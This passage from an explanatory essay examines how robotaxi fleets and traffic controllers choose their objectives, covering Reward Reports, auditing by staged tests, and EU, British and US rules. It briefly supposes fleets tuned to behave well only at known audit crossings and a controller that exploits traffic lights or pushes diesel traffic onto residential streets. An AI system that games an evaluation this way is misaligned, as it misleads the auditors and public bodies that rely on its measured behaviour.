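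The company's choice of sensors matters too, because of the risk of regulatory capture, in which public bodies rebuild streets to suit the cars. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues use two other terms from economics to describe the company's power.

A monopoly is a market with a single seller. As the only supplier of road services, the company could define good driving as avoiding collisions, saving fuel or minimising travel time, whatever anyone else preferred. Its cars would also wear out the roads its software favoured, and the public would pay for the potholes. (Road damage rises steeply with axle weight, so trucks would matter far more here than robotaxis.)

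A monopsony is a market with a single buyer. Regulators, manufacturers and city departments would depend on one fleet operator, like workers in a town with one employer, and would have to support whatever sensors and specifications it chose. The term fits loosely, since the operator, unlike an employer, would not pay the officials who repaint a junction for it.

Gilbert (2021) points out in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that the concept of a jaywalker arose only after cars had "broken" the way roads used to work. He expects self-driving cars to create new activities that nobody can fully anticipate, so people will have to keep discussing what roads are for instead of settling on a definition of fairness beforehand.

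But no single company turned pedestrians into jaywalkers, since many manufacturers sold cars and millions of people drove them. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a new technology can push people off the street, but weakens the claim that this takes a monopoly.

| Step in the argument | Does it require one dominant fleet? |
|---|---|
| Cars that ignore gestures make crossing harder | No, several companies with similar software would have the same effect |
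| An operator's objective imposes costs on other people | No, but a larger fleet imposes more |
| The public cannot get a different objective | Partly, since a city could favour a better competitor, but a pedestrian cannot choose which car comes past |
| The city rebuilds streets to suit the sensors | Partly, since competitors could lobby for the same changes |
| The company can dictate terms to public bodies | Mostly |

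No city seems close to having a dominant fleet. Waymo's whole driverless fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, spread across many cities. Even if they were all in San Francisco, which has several hundred thousand cars, fewer than one car in 50 would be a Waymo. Robotaxis drive much further each day than private cars, so their share of traffic would be higher, but still small.

However, a fleet can influence traffic long before it dominates. On a single-lane street, one car sets the speed for everyone behind it. In the simulations of Interstate 24, controlling 4% of the cars changed how all of them drove.

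Public bodies have also kept more authority than the argument implies. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, although Waymo had earlier declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

Navigation apps may fit the argument better than robotaxis do today, because a few services advise many drivers. When traffic routed by the apps jammed the streets of Los Gatos, the town's director of parks and public works complained that the apps were "not able to respond fast enough to the overload". The town could not change the apps' objective. Drivers could still ignore the advice, though, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

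### What a Reward Report contains

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues want designers to publish a Reward Report, a document that records what a system optimises, why, and what has happened since. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues developed the format and wrote an example about a freeway exit in California, where a central controller recommends speeds and lanes to connected cars to smooth stop-and-go waves.

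The example is fictional. It builds on real simulation research from a project called Flow, but the researchers call the deployment hypothetical and invented the complaints, meetings and dates. It shows how a Reward Report is meant to work, but it is not evidence that one has ever prevented harm.

| Section | What it records | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who built the system, who runs it and since when | Flow's researchers built it, and Caltrans, the state transport department, runs it |
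| Optimization intent | The goal, what the reward counts, what else to monitor, and known failures | Reduce stop-and-go waves, and also monitor throughput, crowding and the longest time any vehicle spends on the stretch |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can object | Oakland and Berkeley can contest the results every six weeks |
| Implementation | The formula, sensors, learning method and data | Retraining at least every six weeks |
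| Evaluation | Tests and the standard to meet | Comparison with traffic before the launch |
| System maintenance | When to revise the document, and a log of changes | Any collision or near miss can prompt a review |

The formula in the example is

$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha\sum_i \max\bigl(h_{\max} - h_i(t),\,0\bigr)$$

$v(t)$ is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between controlled car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. The controller loses points for gaps shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is 1 second. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.1.

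Anyone can use these numbers to calculate how much extra speed offsets the penalty for tailgating. A car that follows half a second behind another loses 0.05 points per step. If 20 controlled cars did this, they would lose 1 point in total, as much as the controller gains when slow traffic speeds up by 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h). A crash ends the simulated run and forfeits later points, but the penalty for tailgating itself is weak. The formula also has no term for buses, cyclists or the streets beyond the exit.

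The change log covers eight months.

| Date | Event in the fictional log | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | First version, tested only in simulation | None needed |
| January 2021 | Launch on the freeway | Meetings every six weeks |
| February | Results worse than in simulation | Stretch of road in the model extended from 500 to 800 metres, and retraining |
| April | The controller disrupts diesel vehicles near the exit | Separate monitoring of diesel traffic, with no change to the reward |
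| May | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit | None |
| June | Residents near Emeryville complain about diesel traffic on their streets | Emergency meeting and a task force |

In June, residents complain of much more noise and slightly more air pollution. Officials check the log and conclude that the controller has discouraged diesel vehicles from using the exit. The reward is a likely explanation, because heavy vehicles accelerate slowly and traffic speeds up when they go elsewhere. In May, the figures could even have seemed like good news, since crowding by diesel vehicles at the exit had also fallen.

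The log helps officials find the cause, but by June they still have no solution. They are considering banning diesel vehicles on residential streets or retraining the controller, and the task force has up to two more regular meetings to report. Its report could come five months after Caltrans first reported the problem.

The document also warns that the controller could cause gridlock on Telegraph Avenue, the city street at the end of the exit, but every traffic measure it lists covers only the controlled stretch. A jam there would show up only if it backed up onto the freeway or someone complained. The document also mentions that buses, cyclists and homeless pedestrians could lose access, but it sets up no separate figures for any of them.

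### Objections to disclosure

Companies can object that their reward functions are trade secrets. A competitor could copy a set of weights that took years to tune. Some drivers would also cut in front of a robotaxi more often if they knew exactly how small a gap makes it brake.

A company can disclose its priorities without disclosing the weights. Waymo's school-bus filing contained no numbers, but its description of the priorities was enough to identify the mistake. A regulator could examine the exact weights in confidence while the public gets a ranking of the priorities and the results.

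Voluntary disclosure probably won't give outsiders enough information. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues also wrote Reward Reports for three systems outside transport, and the two about company systems have gaps. The report on MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has some blank entries and others that list details as undocumented. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, they worked with the designers but still could not say how often Meta would retrain it.

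A second objection is that companies would be reporting on themselves. Whoever writes a Reward Report chooses what to monitor and can leave out whatever looks bad. In the freeway example, Caltrans runs the controller, documents changes in the measures and decides whether to include comments from the public. The cities have some power because they have to agree on what counts as a significant change, but they rely on Caltrans for the data.

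Independent measurement is the best way for outsiders to check a driving system's objective. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures because companies have to report crashes to the federal government. Nobody collects comparable data on how often its cars give way at crossings, although a city could measure this with roadside cameras or by sending people to cross. The city should keep the locations secret, or companies may tune their cars to behave well at those crossings.

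The hardest objection to publishing the objective is that modern driving software may have no single reward that outsiders could read. If the software first learned by imitating people, publishing the penalties added later would show little about whether the car stops for someone waiting at the kerb.

For such systems, outsiders have to infer the objective from behaviour. An auditor could put the software in a simulated car at a crossing where one pedestrian is waiting, then add cars behind it one at a time. If the car gives way with up to four cars behind it and drives on with five, the auditor has found the point at which delay to drivers outweighs delay to the pedestrian. The auditor can repeat the test with a child, a cyclist and a wheelchair user to find the point for each. The auditor needs access to the software but doesn't have to understand how it works.

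Gilbert, Dean and colleagues want documentation to include detailed measurements of behaviour that the reward leaves out. These measurements have to be separate for each group of road users, which takes a lot of data for small groups. If a car gives way about 90% of the time, an auditor needs about 140 encounters to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, an auditor relying on chance would need about 28,000 encounters with pedestrians to get 140 with wheelchair users. Staged tests with wheelchair users would be far quicker.

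### Three legal routes

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues propose using Reward Reports in three existing branches of US law. The first is antitrust law, which limits private market power. Courts could treat a large fleet as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everyone on fair terms. Regulators could also inspect the cars' inputs to make sure they don't exclude any group of road users.

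Antitrust law could address a dominant fleet, but no such fleet exists yet. For decades, US antitrust law has also focused on whether consumers face higher prices or worse products. It is therefore poorly suited to protecting pedestrians whom a robotaxi ignores, because they aren't its customers, and its passengers may be paying less than before.

The second route is liability, which makes those responsible pay for harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to prevent harm it could have foreseen. A Reward Report would help a victim show this, because it would record which risks the designers knew about and which alternatives they rejected.

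It could also help divide the blame. If a fleet learned to exploit the traffic lights in a residential area, the designers might be at fault for not documenting the behaviour, the city for allowing the fleet despite a warning, or the fleet's managers for hiding the warning.

Under this approach, every risk a company writes down can become evidence against it, so a voluntary system would reward companies for writing as little as possible. Liability also works better for injuries than for small losses to many people. If a fleet delays 10,000 people by a minute each, none of them loses enough to justify suing.

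Administrative law, the third route, governs public agencies and requires them to give reasons for important decisions. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues suggest extending some of the agencies' duties, including answering freedom-of-information requests, to companies that take over public functions. They cite a proposal to apply constitutional limits to a company's AI system if it does a job that traditionally belongs to government, if the state pushed the company to act, or if the company and the state are closely intertwined.

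A company that runs a city's traffic lights could meet these conditions, but a robotaxi company that carries paying passengers probably would not. For traffic lights, the city can also write the objective into its contract with the company and require the company to publish average and longest waits for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians. This is simpler and needs no new law.

### What current rules cover

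In December 2026, the rules in the EU, Britain and the United States mostly concern how vehicles behave and whether they are safe.

| Rules | Status | Do they reach the objective? | Do they cover fairness between road users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, traffic management | Main duties start in December 2027 | Yes, if the system counts as a safety component | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act, vehicles | Mostly left to vehicle legislation | Not directly | Not directly |
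| Britain's safety principles | Draft | No, they describe behaviour | Yes, for safety |
| US federal recalls | In force | Only if it is part of a defect | No separate test |
| California permits and data | In force | No, they focus on operation and service | Only through limited public data |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in managing and operating road traffic. Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation that explains the main design choices and states what the system is designed to optimise for. This requirement comes closest of all the rules here to a Reward Report, but the documentation is for authorities and official assessors, not the public.

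*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. Software now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Software used only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient, in ways unrelated to safety, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger people.

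This could exclude many of the traffic lights described earlier. Suppose a city buys a learning controller to shorten queues, and a conventional controller prevents conflicting green lights. A failure of the learning software might endanger nobody. Software that kept pedestrians waiting for 15 minutes would be working as designed, because its objective rewards short queues. The definition fits breakdowns better than harm from a system that works, although a lawyer could argue that people who give up and cross on red are in danger.

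The Act also addresses feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after it goes on the market, its provider has to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. A dispatcher that sends few cars to a district and then learns from the low number of requests has this problem, but the rule applies only if the dispatcher counts as high-risk. The rule is less suited to exo-feedback such as the diesel traffic in Emeryville, which harms people without necessarily biasing the controller's data. It is also unclear whether a fixed model that engineers replace every month "continues to learn".

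Most of these duties don't apply yet. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Traffic management systems are in this group.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, which are on a separate list of products. The European Union plans to add corresponding requirements to the legislation for those products "in due course". Until then, the Act's duty to document what a system optimises doesn't apply to the driving software in a robotaxi.

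Ride-hailing may fall under another part of the Act, which covers systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. That could include a dispatch system that favours drivers who accept most trips they are offered, but probably not one that considers only location.

The Act's fairness rules focus on discrimination and fundamental rights. Disability is a protected characteristic, so the rules could help wheelchair users, but being a pedestrian is not a protected characteristic. Public bodies also don't have to assess how high-risk traffic systems affect fundamental rights before using them, because the Act exempts critical infrastructure from that duty.

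### Britain's safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the full system should start in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

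This process has given the public some say in what good driving means. The government's legal advisers had proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The draft adopts the first. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

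The principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. A company could meet them with any reward function. The Department for Transport left out a principle on explainability because it thinks other parts of the system should deal with explainability. One principle comes closer to addressing how a car learns. If developers use data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, those drivers must be sober, attentive, law-abiding and representative of drivers in Britain. The principle does not clearly cover training data, from which a car could copy drivers' bad habits.

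Fairness gets more attention here than in the other rules. The sixth principle is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The fleet in the earlier example, which saved passengers' lives while cyclist deaths rose from 20 to 30, would probably fail this test. It would probably pass if cyclist deaths fell from 20 to 19, even though passengers received almost all the benefit.

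This principle will be hard to enforce at first. The department rejected a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to provide reliable statistics. Figures for cyclists alone will be even less reliable, so ministers will have to depend on simulations and staged tests. Ministers will also have to report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform, but the department has not yet decided which measures to use. Separate figures for each group of road users would make the sixth principle much easier to check.

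The draft covers risk but contains little about delay. The first principle may cover some waiting at crossings, because Britain's Highway Code says drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting at a zebra crossing. The draft does not cover traffic lights, navigation apps or dispatch.

A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same standard of a competent and careful driver. It would also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. An assessor reviewing it could ask about the objective. In June 2026, the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

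### US federal and California rules

In the United States, manufacturers generally certify their own vehicles instead of getting government approval first. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards and require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A bad objective can be such a defect, as the school-bus recall showed, but the public learns about it only if the company describes it.

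The recall process has no separate test of whether a vehicle treats road users fairly. Outsiders can use federal crash reports to compare injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, but not to compare how long each group waits.

California has more control over where and how robotaxis operate. Its motor vehicle department issues permits and can restrict them, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Waymo could meet the conditions for returning to freeways without disclosing how its software weighs a closed lane against other dangers.

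The state's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, collects data on ride requests and empty miles. These figures could reveal whether a dispatching system underserves some neighbourhoods. Because the public cannot see local trip counts, only the commission and the companies can check for this.
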